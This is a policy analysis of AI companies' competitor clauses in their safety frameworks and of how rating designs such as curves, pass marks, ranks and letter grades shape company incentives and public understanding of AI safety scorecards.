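Meta's February 2025 framework builds the comparison with competitors into its "critical" risk threshold. As Williams and colleagues describe it, a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor has already released a model that enables the same scenario, Meta's model may no longer meet the threshold. Meta would not need to invoke or announce an exception, although Williams and colleagues found it unclear how the company applies the test.

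Anthropic's provisions have changed the most. In 2023 it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions consisted of strict commitments with exceptions.

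Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, reverses this. Anthropic now commits unconditionally to a more modest set of measures, including its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It presents stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and promises to meet or move towards them in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
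|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

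"Highly capable" is a demanding term for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic's commitments to delay also don't cover the situation that worries critics most, in which two competitors are careful and a third is close behind and reckless. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors have strong safeguards, so neither commitment applies. The third row works more like the peer ceiling, because a single careful competitor can raise the standard.

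Anthropic later softened the policy's apparent permission to continue. Since April 2026 it has said that it may also pause in other situations, and in version 3.4 of the policy, from July, it says it "would strongly consider" doing so. This leaves the decision to Anthropic, so an outsider could not show that the company had broken a promise by continuing.

### Why the companies want these clauses

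The companies mainly argue that the public is exposed to the total risk from all AI models, and one company can reduce only part of it. Suppose two models could help someone make a biological weapon, but one blocks almost every dangerous request and the other almost none. A determined person will use the second, so further work on the first prevents very little harm. FAR.AI, which has no model to sell, also thinks that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. Google concludes that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt them.

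Anthropic also argued in version 3.0 that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive similarly told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had introduced its existing protections alone and at a reasonable cost, but that stricter ones might be impossible without collective action. For example, RAND's highest security level is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and RAND considers it currently unachievable without help from the national security community.

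Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But when its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and away from safety rules.

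Honesty is another argument for the change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that a demanding pledge can distort a company's judgment. If crossing a threshold would force a pause, the company has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. It also has a reason to call the added risk small if that is the condition for an exception. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first, but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. They also valued its new public reports on overall risk, though Anthropic still largely judges itself.

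### The charge of a race to the bottom

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that four leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause, some by citing competitors, and Axios quoted them as calling this "moving the goalposts". The institute recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse the change. Axios pointed out that several reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action on AI risk, so their judgment may not represent the whole field. But Williams and colleagues give reasons for concern that don't depend on trusting the reviewers.

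The argument about total risk fails for many kinds of harm. Suppose a chatbot with 200 million users gives dangerous medical advice that injures one user in a million, or 200 people. If the company relaxes its safeguards and the rate doubles, another 200 people get hurt, however bad the competitor's chatbot is. Even for deliberate misuse, two models with different strengths can be more dangerous together than either is alone.

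Companies may also misjudge their competitors. A company can't properly use a clause like OpenAI's without knowing how dangerous a competitor's model is and how well that model's safeguards work. Competitors keep some safeguards secret, and companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

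Small concessions can add up. Suppose companies relax their safeguards ten times in response to one another, and each time decide that a 5 percent increase in total risk isn't meaningful. The risk grows by a factor of

1.05¹⁰ = 1.63,

or 63 percent, although no single step looked serious. Standards could also fall suddenly if one reckless release led several companies to use their clauses at once. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

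The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing development. Their support depends on several companies in several countries stopping together on verifiable terms, and none has committed to go first. Every company could therefore prefer a joint pause and still keep developing AI because it is waiting for the others.

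The evidence that standards have drifted downward is strong for written commitments but much weaker for actual safeguards. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections in February 2026, and Anthropic wrote at the time that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Similar changes at several companies also don't prove that one caused another, since they all face the same costs and politics. Peer influence has also raised standards. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later built filters like Anthropic's against biological misuse.

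### Comparisons under the European code

The European Union's code of practice could limit these comparisons. It allows companies to do less testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but the reference model's own risks must be acceptable and the company must know a great deal about how it works. A company could therefore more easily use its own earlier model than a competitor's secret one. This kind of comparison is much safer than a competitor clause, because a dangerous model doesn't qualify as a reference.

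The code is more permissive about model theft. Williams and colleagues read it as allowing a company to compare its security risks with those of openly released models, since guarding a model closely achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable one. They found it less clear whether a company may use a competitor's weak safeguards against misuse or loss of control to justify its own.

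### How grades register a shared retreat

In the earlier example, Company A and Company B each scored 40 and the peer ceiling was 60. Suppose both now weaken their commitment to pause. A's score on that criterion falls from 75 to 25, and B's falls from 25 to 0.

| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | 40 → 20 | 40 → 30 |
| Rank | Joint first → second | Joint first → first |
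| Share of the current peer ceiling | 67% → 50% | 67% → 75% |

Both companies got worse on the absolute scores. The ranking makes B look better, even though B abandoned its commitment entirely. B also appears to improve relative to the peer ceiling, because A's decline lowered the ceiling from 60 to 40.

An absolute grade reflects a company's retreat from its pledges only if the standard gives enough weight to what the company gave up. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all weakened their pledges to pause, but only Google DeepMind got a lower grade for safety frameworks from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026. Anthropic's and Meta's grades improved, and OpenAI's stayed the same.

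A checklist can show the loss on a single criterion. When Google DeepMind added a provision in September 2025 for comparing its risks with competitors', SaferAI lowered its score for defining a risk tolerance. Such a change hardly affects the overall score. Stelling and colleagues treated the provision as new, but Williams and colleagues found a broader one in the previous version of the policy, so the two teams would probably disagree about how much Google DeepMind had weakened it.

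A rater can use peer practice as a standard and still keep that standard from falling. It could calculate the ceiling from the best score that any company has ever earned on each criterion, including scores for commitments that companies have since dropped. In the example, the ceiling would stay at 60, and A would fall to 33 percent of it and B to 50 percent. European transport regulators use a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

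A record ceiling could sometimes penalize a sensible change. In 2024, Anthropic extended its required interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Under a record ceiling, Anthropic would lose points even if the new schedule improved its testing. The rater would need to allow exceptions for changes that a company can justify. This is easier if companies publish their reasons with each revision, as Anthropic did for version 3.0.

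## What economic models say about curves, cut scores and coarse grades

A grading scheme can change what companies do if they expect to benefit from a better grade. Economists have modelled this effect for employees, pupils and manufacturers. Their results are fairly consistent on when a curve works better than a fixed standard, but much less so on how many grades a rater should use.

*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2024) studies a setting where ratings are the only tool for motivating people to invest in quality. The Future of Life Institute is in much the same position. It can't pay or fine a company, so its grades matter only if customers, employees, investors or governments react to them. The natural benchmark in the paper is publishing everyone's exact quality, since the market can then reward every small improvement. Broader grades remove some of those rewards, so a rater needs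 a reason to use them.

### Contests and fixed standards

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compare several ways of paying workers. A worker's output is the skill he has invested in, plus luck. An employer can pay for each unit of output, pay a bonus to everyone who beats a fixed standard, or hold a contest in which only the order of finish counts. In a contest between two equal workers, each one invests until the cost of a little more skill equals

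(winner's prize − loser's prize) × the resulting increase in his chance of winning.

If luck plays a large part, extra skill barely changes the chance of winning, and the employer needs a bigger gap between the prizes to get the same effort.

When workers don't mind risk, all three schemes can produce the same efficient level of investment, so a curve is not inherently more motivating than a standard. A curve has an advantage if ranking people is cheaper than measuring their output, or if the same luck affects everyone.

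Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, give the example of salesmen whose region is in an economic slump that the national office can't observe. With a fixed sales target, a hard-working salesman may miss his bonus because of the slump. In a contest, the slump doesn't affect who wins, because it lowers every salesman's total by the same amount. But the contest adds noise of its own, because a salesman can lose to a rival who got lucky.

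Lazear and Rosen's formulas show which effect is larger. Call the variance of each worker's own luck σ² and the variance of the shared shock s². The noise in each comparison is

- against a fixed standard: σ² + s²
- against one rival: σ² + σ² = 2σ².

The contest is less noisy if s² is greater than σ². Green and Stokey extend the comparison to larger groups of identical workers who dislike risk. The best contest does worse than the best individual contracts if there is no shared shock, but better if the shock is unpredictable enough. With enough workers, the best contest does as well as if the employer could see the shock directly.

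Nine companies may be enough to get some of this benefit. If a rater compared each company with the average of the other eight, the luck of those eight would add only σ²/8 to the noise, so the comparison would be less noisy than a fixed standard whenever s² exceeded σ²/8. This extends the simple formula above and assumes that the companies' own luck is independent.

### The common shock in AI

The most likely common shock is the rater's own error. Lazear and Rosen mention a supervisor whose biased assessments affect all workers similarly. If the institute's panel becomes stricter or rewrites a scale, every score may fall even though no company has changed. Grading on a curve would remove this error, but the rater can also correct it and keep a fixed standard by rescoring the old evidence on the new scale.

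Outside events can also affect every company, such as the discovery of an attack that defeats all existing safeguards. A curve would then avoid blaming companies for bad luck. That is fair if the grade is meant to reward effort, as when the national office wants to know how hard its salesmen worked. But citizens want to know whether the AI systems are safe, and a curve wouldn't show them that the danger had increased.

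In the models, a common shock is something that happens to all the contestants. The leading companies' retreat from their pledges to pause looks like one, but the companies chose it. Grading on a curve would excuse the retreat as if they had no control over it.

Green and Stokey also assume that the shock adds or subtracts the same amount for everyone. But rapid progress in AI probably makes risk management harder mainly for the companies with the most capable models, so comparing them with companies further behind would not cancel out that effect.

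### Collusion, sabotage and unequal rivals

Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants don't communicate or collude, and don't know who their opponents will be. AI companies know their competitors well and read one another's policies. If all nine cut their safety work equally, each would save money and keep its rank, whereas under a fixed standard every company's grade would fall. They wouldn't need a secret agreement to do this, since each could follow the others.

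In Lazear and Rosen's tournament model, a contestant's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two contestants' outputs, so taking a point from a rival helps as much as gaining one. They don't model sabotage, but the incentive for it follows from their set-up. A company that cared only about its rank could hire away a competitor's safety staff or keep a useful safeguard secret. Secrecy would be especially harmful, because a safeguard that works for one model may also protect users of another. Under a fixed standard, sharing the safeguard wouldn't lower the company's grade. Some attacks on rivals would help the public, though, such as exposing a real failure that a competitor had hidden.

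Lazear and Rosen also find that when strong and weak workers compete together, one group usually invests too much and the other too little. They suggest sorting contestants by past performance or giving handicaps. Separate leagues for the top three AI companies and the other six would give Meta and the companies below it something to win. However, "first in the second division" could sound reassuring even if the company's models are dangerous.

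Relative standards can also fall over time. In Sobel (2000), *A Model of Declining Standards*, a candidate passes by performing at least as well as a representative member of the elite, the people who have already passed. The standard falls when the judge's preferences change and otherwise stays constant. For example, an elite may have worked hard on testing because judges used to value it. If judges start to value governance instead, newcomers need only match the elite's mediocre governance.

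### Broad grades and status

Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) find in *Grading exams* that broad letter grades often motivate students better than exact scores when the students care mainly about their rank in class.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A strong student scores 90 if she works and 80 if she doesn't. A weaker student scores 60 if he works and 50 if he doesn't. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student comes first whether or not either of them works. If the teacher instead gives an A from 85, a B from 55 and a C below that, the strong student has to work to be sure of staying ahead, because otherwise she may share a B with her classmate. If she sometimes has a bad day and gets a B even though she worked, he also has a reason to work, because a B would then tie him with her.

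Dubey and Geanakoplos also find that absolute grading motivates students better than a curve if their scores are independent. This fits Green and Stokey's result, since there is no common shock for a curve to remove when scores are independent.

Anthropic is in a position similar to the strong student's. In July 2026 it led OpenAI by 0.38 points, so it could have lost 0.37 and still come first, though its letter grade would have fallen from a C+ to a C, the same as OpenAI's. But the Future of Life Institute also publishes scores to two decimals, so readers could still see who was ahead. To get the full effect of broad grades, the institute would have to withhold the decimals, which would make its work harder to check.

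Other models of status give conflicting advice about the size of the top grade:

- Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, find that the top category should contain only one contestant. For a broad class of ability distributions, many categories are best, but two can achieve at least half as much output.
- Goel (2022), in *Optimal grading contests*, also singles out the best performer. Whether to separate the others depends on how ability varies among them.
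- *Status classification by lottery contests* (2025) reaches the opposite result for contests in which effort buys a better chance of winning, as extra tickets do in a lottery. Higher categories should then contain more contestants than lower ones, although this may change if contestants also receive money.

Before choosing among these designs, a rater would need to know how luck affects AI companies' grades and whether companies want status itself or the sales it brings. With only nine companies to grade, the rater has little data for estimating either.

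### Persuading companies to be graded

In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) give a different reason for broad grades, which applies even if the rater wants only to inform the public. Certification takes time and money, and a mediocre company may not apply if the public will learn exactly how mediocre it is. A broad grade groups it with better companies, so it has more reason to apply.

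In their simplest case, companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company knows its own quality, and being certified costs the equivalent of 40 points of reputation. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only companies above 80 apply. A company at exactly 80 gets 80 − 40 = 40 by applying, and also gets 40 by staying away, because the public assumes it has the average quality of the uncertified companies. The table compares this with two coarser schemes.

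| Scheme | Who applies | Typical error in the public's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Companies above 80 | 21 points |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50 | Companies above 50 | 14 points |
| A plain pass from 40 to 80, exact scores above | Companies above 40 | 10 points |

(The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.) The third scheme loses some information about companies between 40 and 80, but this adds less error than having no information about them at all. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove more generally that exact grading is never the most informative choice in their model. Existing labels fit their explanation. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels they found gave fine or exact grades.

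This argument hardly applies to the current AI scorecards, because the raters don't need a company's permission to grade it. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey in 2026, Axios reported, but still received grades. They were also the four lowest-ranked companies. The model would predict that weak companies stay silent, but their silence may also have lowered their grades.

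The case for coarse grades is stronger for audits that require access to confidential records. A company might let auditors in if they will publish only "pass" or one of a few levels, but refuse if they will publish a score of 43. If a law requires the audit, the rater doesn't need to persuade companies to take part and can publish the details. The model takes quality as fixed, so it doesn't show which scheme would make companies safer.

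### Where to put a pass mark

Costrell (1994), in *A Simple Model of Educational Standards*, models a labor market in which employers see only whether a pupil has a diploma. Each pupil has a highest standard he is willing to meet. He does just enough to pass if the school sets the pass mark below that standard, and makes no effort if the school sets it above.

Suppose the most that each of 100 pupils can achieve is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the pass mark is 50. The 50 pupils who can pass do just enough to pass, so they produce 50 × 50 = 2,500 units of achievement. Raising the mark to 60 adds 10 units from each of the 40 who still pass, or 400 units. But the ten who can no longer pass give up, which removes 50 units each, or 500 units. Total achievement falls to 2,400. A policymaker who cares more about the weakest pupils sets the mark below 50.

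A pupil who drops out mainly harms himself, while an AI company that gives up on a voluntary grade can keep releasing models with fewer precautions. If the law requires a pass before release, a company that can't pass has to hold the model back, so the public isn't exposed to it. A strict pass mark therefore makes more sense for a licence than for a grade that affects only reputation.

Costrell also considers what happens if employers see every pupil's exact achievement. Pupils at the bottom make some effort because it now earns them something, and those at the top do more because employers can now see it. Pupils who had reluctantly worked to reach the pass mark do less. The case for exact information gets stronger as pupils differ more. AI companies differ widely, with scores spanning more than half the institute's scale, so this model favours publishing scores rather than just a pass or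 fail.

*Sorting and Grading* (2022) similarly finds that the grading rule that best motivates a student depends on the student's ability. A rater that grades nine very different companies on one scale can't choose the best rule for each.

### An illustration with the July 2026 scores

The effect of each scheme depends on how far companies are from the next reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raising a score by 0.1 costs a company 1 unit and crossing a boundary earns it 5. Each company can raise its score once before the next edition and assumes the others' scores won't change. It will do so only if the boundary is less than 0.5 points away.

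The boundary could be a single pass mark at 3.0, the score of the company ranked just above, or the next letter grade. The table gives the cost of reaching each one. It leaves out the extra hundredth of a point needed to overtake a competitor.

| Company | Score | Pass mark at 3.0 | One rank higher | Next letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 3.4 | already first | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
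| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 9.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 16.8 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 21.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 21.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 23.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 25.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 26.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| **Companies that move** | | **1** | **7** | **9** |
| **Total points gained** | | **0.34** | **1.64** | **1.63** |

With the pass mark, only Anthropic gains by improving. With the ranking, every company except Anthropic and Meta tries to move up. OpenAI overtakes Anthropic and Z.ai overtakes Meta, because Anthropic and Meta do not improve. The other five companies spend 8.2 units in total but keep the same ranks, because the competitor ahead of each one also improves. The public still benefits from their better practices, but the companies may not make the effort again.

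With letter grades, all nine companies improve and get their reward. Their total improvement is almost the same as under the ranking, but no company's reward depends on what its competitors do.

The comparison favours letters in one way, because each small step is worth 5 units. A company climbing from an F to a B would cross eight boundaries and earn 40. If a pass at 3.0 were also worth 40, all nine companies would aim for it and gain 15.53 points in total. If the whole climb were worth only 5, each step would be worth 0.625, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI would improve. They would gain 0.11 points between them, less than Anthropic alone gains with the pass mark. So the example shows which companies each scheme would prompt to improve, but it can't show which scheme produces the most improvement.

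### Whether failing grades discourage improvement

A strict scale can still give companies a reason to improve if the next result that anyone will notice is within reach. In the example, if the rater publishes only a pass or fail at 3.0, eight of the nine companies will fail whatever they do and have no reason to improve, as a critic of strict scales might argue. Publishing letter grades below the pass mark on the same scale avoids this problem, because a company with a low grade can be close to a slightly better one.

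Another drawback of failing every company is that it helps the weakest one. *The Impact of Educational Standards on the Level and Distribution of Earnings* (1998) finds that higher standards can raise the earnings of the least able workers, partly because more people end up in the same category as them. That is good for a struggling school-leaver, but if a customer knows only that all nine AI companies failed, the weakest company benefits in the same way from being grouped with Anthropic.

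Betts and Costrell distinguish two reasons a higher standard may increase the failure rate. Some people do the same work as before and now fall below the line, while others become discouraged and do less. Only the second reason supports the critic's argument. If a rater raised its pass mark and a company went from passing to failing, the new grade alone would not show that the company had cut its safety work in response.

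The argument is stronger at the bottom of the institute's scale. An F covers a wider range of scores than most other letters, so at the example's prices a company below 0.2 would find a D- too expensive. The rater could fix this by splitting the F into two or three grades. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2020) gives some support for more detail at the bottom. In its model, when effort mainly makes very bad outcomes less likely, the best ratings group the good outcomes together and distinguish among the poor ones, which discourages negligence. Safety work plausibly fits that description, although the model concerns noisy signs of effort in general and not AI.

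Grading on a curve would be a worse remedy, because a leader that already has the top grade gains nothing by doing more. Lowering the pass mark to 1.0 would motivate Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI in the example, but it would also imply to the public that a company with a D is good enough. A rater can avoid that by keeping the pass mark at the level the evidence supports and adding smaller grade steps below it to reward progress.

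### What a grade is worth, and what a point measures

The models can't determine how much a company values a better grade. In the example, OpenAI would aim for the pass mark if passing were worth more than 7.2 units, and all nine companies would if it were worth more than 26.7. A company that recruits researchers by promising to be careful probably values a good grade more than one that sells mainly on price. The cost of earning a better grade is just as uncertain, since some points require only a written policy and others require new research.

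The models also take for granted that output is worth having. An employer who pays for sales gets sales, but a rater who rewards points gets safety only if the points measure it. As eWeek noted, the index scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. Suppose Mistral matched Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing and changed nothing else. Its grade in that domain would rise by at least 2.3 points, and its overall score by

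2.3 ÷ 6 = 0.38,

from 0.33 to 0.71. That is just enough to turn its F into a D-. Outsiders would know more about Mistral, which is useful, but the company would not have tested its models any better or made them harder to misuse. The more Mistral's customers cared about the letter, the more tempting this route would be.

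## Experiments on how readers understand letters, numbers and ranks

People may react differently to a grade depending on whether it is shown as a letter, a number or a rank. No published experiment appears to have tested this with AI safety grades. The closest evidence mostly concerns American schools. Since 2001, federal law has required every state to report on its schools but has let each one choose the format, which gave researchers a reason to compare formats.

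### The same school as a letter, a percentage and a label

In *Informing or shaping public opinion?* (2014), Jacobsen, Snyder and Saultz tested whether the format of a school's report card changes how good the school seems. Each person in a nationally representative sample of over 1,100 saw a report card in one randomly chosen format and judged the school's quality. The formats included a letter grade, the percentage of students who met educational goals, and a label such as "Advanced" or "Basic".

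Letter grades made good schools look better and weak schools look worse. The researchers reported in the education magazine Kappan that people who saw an A were significantly more satisfied with the school than people who saw "90% proficient" or "Advanced", which were supposed to be equivalent. People who saw a C were much less satisfied than people who saw "Basic".

This shows that letters provoke stronger reactions than the other formats, but not that the reactions are too strong. "Basic" may be a euphemism that makes readers too complacent. The result also depends on which grades the researchers paired, and nobody knows what percentage corresponds to a C for an AI company. To an American, the C that Anthropic's safety framework got in July 2025 would probably look better than SaferAI's 36 percent, even though letters made weak schools look worse.

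### Telling people their own schools' grade

*Making the Grade* (Henderson and Davis, 2024) used real grades instead of invented ones. In a 2016 telephone survey of 1,001 adults in Louisiana, interviewers told a randomly chosen group what grade the state had given their local school district. They then asked all respondents to grade the local schools. The table shows the answers in percent. The "told" columns are calculated from the published statistical model's coefficients.

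| Respondent's own grade for local schools | C district, not told | C district, told | A district, not told | A district, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 4 | 30 | 37 |
| B | 23 | 27 | 37 | 31 |
| C | 31 | 40 | 25 | 27 |
| D or F | 29 | 23 | 8 | 5 |
| Unsure | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

In districts graded C, hearing the grade cut the share of people who gave their schools an A from 16 to 4 percent. Henderson and Davis found no statistically clear improvement in districts graded A, and concluded that people respond more to bad letter grades than to good ones.

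The evidence that a C lowers respondents' ratings is stronger than the evidence that an A doesn't raise them. Only 159 respondents lived in A districts, and the share who gave an A rose by 7 points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no change. In C districts, the share who gave a D or an F also appears to have fallen slightly. Some of the change may therefore be ordinary learning, with people moving towards the official grade from above and below.

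Henderson and Davis also compared letters with stars, using 3,459 responses from surveys between 2004 and 2017. Louisiana gave its districts up to five stars until 2010 and then switched to letters. The comparison isn't an experiment, since other things changed over those years, but it covers districts with similar test results under both systems:

| Students at grade level | Rating under the star system | Letter | Change in public opinion, on a five-point scale |
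|---|---|---|---|
| About 40% | "Academically unacceptable" | D | −0.41 (about a third of a standard deviation) |
| About 75% | Three stars | A | +0.23 (about a fifth) |

The improvement in the second row is easy to explain, because an A is the top grade and three stars was only the middle of the scale. The fall in the first row is more surprising, because "academically unacceptable" sounds worse than a D. Henderson and Davis think this happened because most Americans have received letter grades and immediately recognise a bad one, while an official phrase takes some interpreting.

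If AI grades work the same way, letters will mostly hurt the companies, since the best grade in July 2026 was a C+. Letters would then suit a rater that wanted to alarm the public. A rater that wanted to avoid both alarm and complacency would first have to find out how its readers interpret each format.

### How a rank changes the reading of a score

Olsen's *Compared to What?* (2017) tested whether people judge performance more by comparison with other organisations or with the past. In two experiments within a survey of 3,443 Danish citizens, participants saw figures on education and unemployment beside randomly assigned reference points. Comparisons with others influenced their evaluations almost twice as much as comparisons with the past. Going by this result, Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index would impress readers more than the 0.22 points it gained.

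*How Historical and Social Comparisons Influence Interpretations of Performance Information* (Webeck and Nicholson-Crotty, 2020) reports a similar preregistered test on 300 American managers, half of them from the public sector. Every manager read that 77 percent of a high school's students had passed an English exam, and rated the school from 0 to 100. Some managers also learned the school's rank among ten local schools and whether its pass rate had risen or fallen by 2 percent.

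| Information shown beside the 77 percent | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Third of ten, pass rate up | 74.4 |
| Third of ten, pass rate down | 73.5 |
| Seventh of ten, pass rate up | 60.3 |
| Seventh of ten, pass rate down | 62.6 |

Ranking seventh lowered the school's rating by 12 to 14 points, while ranking third did not raise it. The direction of change made no clear difference. The published test statistics imply that ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a 14-point drop is a large effect of roughly 0.85 standard deviations. The paper reports an effect of 3.19, which doesn't fit its other results. In a second experiment, the school had a 79 percent pass rate in maths, and managers rated it almost 13 points lower if they learned that it was in the bottom half of local schools.

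The managers who marked the school down may have had good reason. A pass rate of 77 percent means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the exam was, as Glass's reading-test items showed. A low rank is evidence that the exam was easy. The experiment still shows that a rank can substantially change a reader's judgment even when the reader also has the score.

Students judging their own results seem to respond more to their scores than to their percentile ranks. *Absolute Standing Feedback Is More Influential than Relative Standing Feedback* reports three laboratory experiments in which college students took maths tests and were randomly assigned a high or low score and a high or low percentile. The score strongly and consistently affected their satisfaction, while the percentile had a weaker effect in one experiment and no significant effect in the other two.

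One explanation for the difference is that students have years of experience with maths scores and know how to feel about a low one, but few people know what pass rate to expect from a school. A letter grade such as C+ is more like the maths score, and a decimal such as 2.66 out of 4.3 is more like the pass rate. If this explanation is right, a rank would influence readers less beside the letter than beside the decimal.

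### Whether first place hides a low grade

Third place didn't raise the school's rating among the managers, and a high percentile did little to console students with low scores. Neither result gives much support to the worry that ranking AI companies will make a mediocre one look good because it is "first of nine."

However, both groups saw the absolute result. People who read only that Anthropic came first have no absolute result to weigh against the rank. The managers' experiment also left out the most relevant case, a bad school ranked first. The managers thought the school with a 77 percent pass rate was reasonably good even without a rank, and it never came first. A closer test would show readers a school that most people consider bad and tell some of them that it is the best in the area.

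The second experiment in *Making the Grade* gave people ranks without scores. In 2017, interviewers told some of 1,012 Louisiana residents where their district ranked among the state's 69 for the share of students working at grade level. Low ranks did not have the especially damaging effect on opinions that low letters had seemed to have. The state based its letters on much the same test results, so the difference probably comes from the format. People may find it harder to judge whether 40th of 69 is bad than whether a C is.

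Last place is much easier to interpret when nine AI companies are ranked. If readers of AI safety grades react like the managers, publishing ranks beside the scores will hurt Mistral more than it helps Anthropic. But Olsen found only some evidence that people react more strongly to bad comparisons than to good ones, so Anthropic might still benefit.

### Small differences near a cutoff

Jacobsen and colleagues compared schools with clearly different results. None of these experiments measured how different two organisations seem to readers when their scores fall just on either side of a cutoff. Letters probably exaggerate such small gaps, because readers react strongly to letters and a tiny change in the score can change the letter.

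Parents in Kentucky noticed the problem when Jacobsen and colleagues joined them for training on school report cards. One parent complained in Kappan that a school with 61.2 points was labelled "needs improvement" while one with 61.8 was "proficient". The parents could object because they saw the numbers beside the labels, and some of them became sceptical of the data altogether. Someone who saw only OpenAI's C in July 2026 could not tell how close it was to a C+.

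Decimals can also exaggerate small differences. Glazerman and colleagues (2020) varied five features of mock school report cards. They found that parents were more likely to choose schools that scored high on a quality if the report card showed that quality in finer detail, or as an icon instead of a number or graph (summarised in Regional Educational Laboratory Mid-Atlantic, 2021). A reader may therefore prefer Z.ai to Alibaba Cloud because of the 0.01 points between them.

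### Showing several formats together

Printing the grade, the score and the rank side by side doesn't reliably solve the problem. Every manager in the experiment by Webeck and Nicholson-Crotty saw the 77 percent pass rate, but a low rank still lowered their ratings by 12 points or more. Good news about past performance didn't offset the low rank either.

In a Louisiana experiment, some residents learned how their district ranked for students' improvement from year to year. A poor rank made them less likely to give their schools an A, but this effect disappeared among people who also learned the district's rank for students at grade level. It's unclear whether these people reached a more balanced view or found two ranks harder to use than one.

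More formats can also make a report harder to understand. In the experiment by Glazerman and colleagues, people answered factual questions more accurately when they saw numbers alone than when graphs or icons were added, although they liked the plain numbers less. These effects were small. The best combination of all five features improved correct answers by 5 percentage points and satisfaction by 6. The parents in Kentucky had a letter, a rank, a percentile and a raw score for the same school, and one said these allowed "all kinds of different interpretations".

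Most of the experiments can't show whether a second format corrects a mistake, because participants answered only one question, about how good a school was. A reader could reasonably answer by comparing the school with a fixed standard or with neighbouring schools. An experiment on AI grades should have participants judge separately whether a company does enough to manage its risks and whether it does more than its competitors.

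Three randomly chosen groups could read about a company with a C+, a company that came first of nine, or a company with both results. If a rank hides a low level, people who see only the rank will more often say that the company does enough. If showing both corrects this, the third group will answer the question about doing enough in the same way as the people who saw only the C+. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two groups, each group would need about

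2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.15² ≈ 700 people,

or 2,100 in total. Online panels can supply that many within an ordinary research budget, so a rater could run the test before its next edition.

### Applying the results to AI companies

Americans know what a C+ means, but readers elsewhere may not. In much of Europe, people see letter grades most often on household appliances. Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, studied the replacement of a European fridge scale that ran from A+++ to D, where a plain A was only the fourth of seven grades. Someone used to that scale might wonder how many grades lie above a C+. A rater with international readers should print the whole scale beside each grade.

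Replacing letters with words doesn't solve this problem. In 2023, British Columbia replaced letter grades for younger pupils with "emerging", "developing", "proficient" and "extending". The Fraser Institute's *BC's Descriptive Grading on Report Cards Has Parents Yearning for the ABCs* reports a survey in which 57 percent of Canadian parents found "emerging" unclear, and only 28 percent could identify what it meant. The institute is a think tank, and its survey didn't compare randomly assigned formats. Still, maturity levels such as "weak" and "moderate" may cause similar trouble in safety ratings, because a reader can understand both words without knowing whether "moderate" is good enough.

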